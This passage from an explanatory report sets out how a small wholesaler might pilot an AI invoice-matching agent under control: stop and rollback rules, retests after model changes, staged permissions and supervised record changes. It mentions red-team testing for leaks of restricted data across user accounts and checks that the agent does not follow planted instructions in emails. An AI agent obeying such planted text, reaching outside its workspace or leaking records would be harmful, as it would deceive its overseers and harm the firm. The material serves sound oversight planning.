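Mondaq advises separating problems that need a fix and a retest from those that should pause or end the pilot. The wholesaler should write its own list of both kinds before the agent gets live access, because a manager who has just announced a success will be reluctant to stop the pilot.

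| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent makes an ordinary error and a clerk catches it | Log it and continue |
| A serious error gets past the clerks | Grant no new access until the finance manager knows the cause |
| Five serious errors in 300 proposals, caught or not | Return to the previous stage |
| The agent reaches something outside its workspace, or an approval gate fails | Stop the agent immediately |
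| The vendor changes the model without notice | Pause until the agent passes its tests again |

The limit of five is based on the assumption that the firm can tolerate a serious error rate of 0.5 per cent. At that rate, the firm would expect one or two serious errors in a batch of 300 proposals, and fewer than 2 per cent of batches would contain five or more. With a limit of two, the firm would interrupt an acceptable agent in almost half of all batches.

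Rollback means returning to an earlier state, and it may involve the agent's permissions, its instructions and its model. The IT manager can withdraw a permission in seconds by disabling a credential. Restoring the previous instructions is also easy if somebody saved them. The previous model may no longer be available. If so, the clerks have to match invoices by hand until the new model passes its tests, and they can do that only if they have kept in practice.

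Changes to records are harder to undo, because restoring last night's backup would also remove the clerks' work since then. If the agent has its own account and the accounting system keeps the earlier value of each changed record, the IT manager can list the agent's changes and reverse only those. The firm should rehearse this on ten dummy records before the agent enters its first real match.

The retest should depend on what changed. After a model change, the wholesaler should compare the new model's results on the 100 synthetic invoices with the old model's, invoice by invoice, because the totals could match even if the new model corrected three currency errors but missed three duplicates that the old one caught. After adding or updating a tool, the wholesaler should also repeat the acceptance test of permissions. If the data changes, for example because the firm takes over another wholesaler's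 suppliers, the synthetic invoices may no longer resemble the real ones, and a few weeks of shadow mode would reveal more.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a similar method for the rules that allow or block an agent's actions. The method reruns a fixed set of cases under the proposed rules and lists every decision that changes, so that somebody can inspect newly allowed actions before the rules take effect. A firm can also run a new rule in shadow mode first. Most of the system's test cases were synthetic, but a small firm could do the comparison in a spreadsheet.

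Somebody has to be responsible for noticing changes. At PwC Singapore, the team that builds the report-drafting agent monitors changes to the model and handles updates, so its users don't have to. At the wholesaler, the IT manager should do this. Otherwise the clerks may be the first to notice a change, when familiar invoices start to go wrong.

### The objection to isolated pilots

The chief information officer of Globant, a technology company, argues in TechRadar's *From Black Box to White Box* that isolating agents creates an illusion of safety, removes the context they need to do useful work, and typically results in an expensive prototype that nobody uses. The article claims that nearly 95 per cent of AI pilots stall before live use because firms lose confidence in how the systems behave, but it cites no study for the figure or the cause.

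The objection is partly right at the wholesaler. When an invoice is higher than the order, it is often because a buyer accepted a price rise by email. The November agent can't see that email, so it flags a difference that a clerk with access to the mailbox could settle in a minute. A trial without emails will therefore underestimate what the agent could do with them.

The article recommends "progressive exposure", giving the agent more data and tools as its behaviour proves reliable. The clerks can help choose what to add by noting in the failure log which missing record would have settled each case. If 12 of 30 flagged invoices needed an email and only one needed a contract, the agent should get access to the mailbox first.

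Adding one permission at a time also makes it easier to trace errors. If the wholesaler gives the agent emails, contracts and the live order system in the same week and errors double, it won't know which one caused the increase. More context also means more steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a four-step task without error 96 per cent of the time, but a 20-step task only 82 per cent.

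The IT manager has to consider the agent's permissions together at every stage, since two that are safe alone may be dangerous in combination. When more people start to use the agent, the firm also needs to check that nobody can use it to obtain records they aren't allowed to see. City Developments, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test its internal agent for this, using seven user accounts and covering four areas of the business. The testers posed as restricted users, asked questions indirectly over several turns, and compared the answers with those that authorised users received. The wholesaler could run a similar test by asking about suppliers' prices from a sales assistant's account.

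A cautious timetable for the wholesaler might look like this.

| Period in 2027 | New permission | What the firm needs to see before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | Read every redacted invoice in shadow mode | No serious errors on plain invoices |
| March and April | Read live orders and deliveries, and place proposals in the clerks' queue | Clerks still catch most planted errors |
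| May and June | Read one mailbox of correspondence about orders | Fewer unresolved invoices, and no planted instructions followed |
| From July | Record plain matches that a fixed rule confirms | No further access planned |

The tests in the last column matter more than the dates, and a stage that fails its test should last longer. From March the agent reads live records, so the firm has to review what it discloses to the vendor. From July the agent reads text from outsiders, has access to private data and changes records. Meta's Rule of Two requires supervision for this combination, so a clerk should approve each day's list of recorded matches before anyone pays. The agent can't change bank details or release a payment at any stage.
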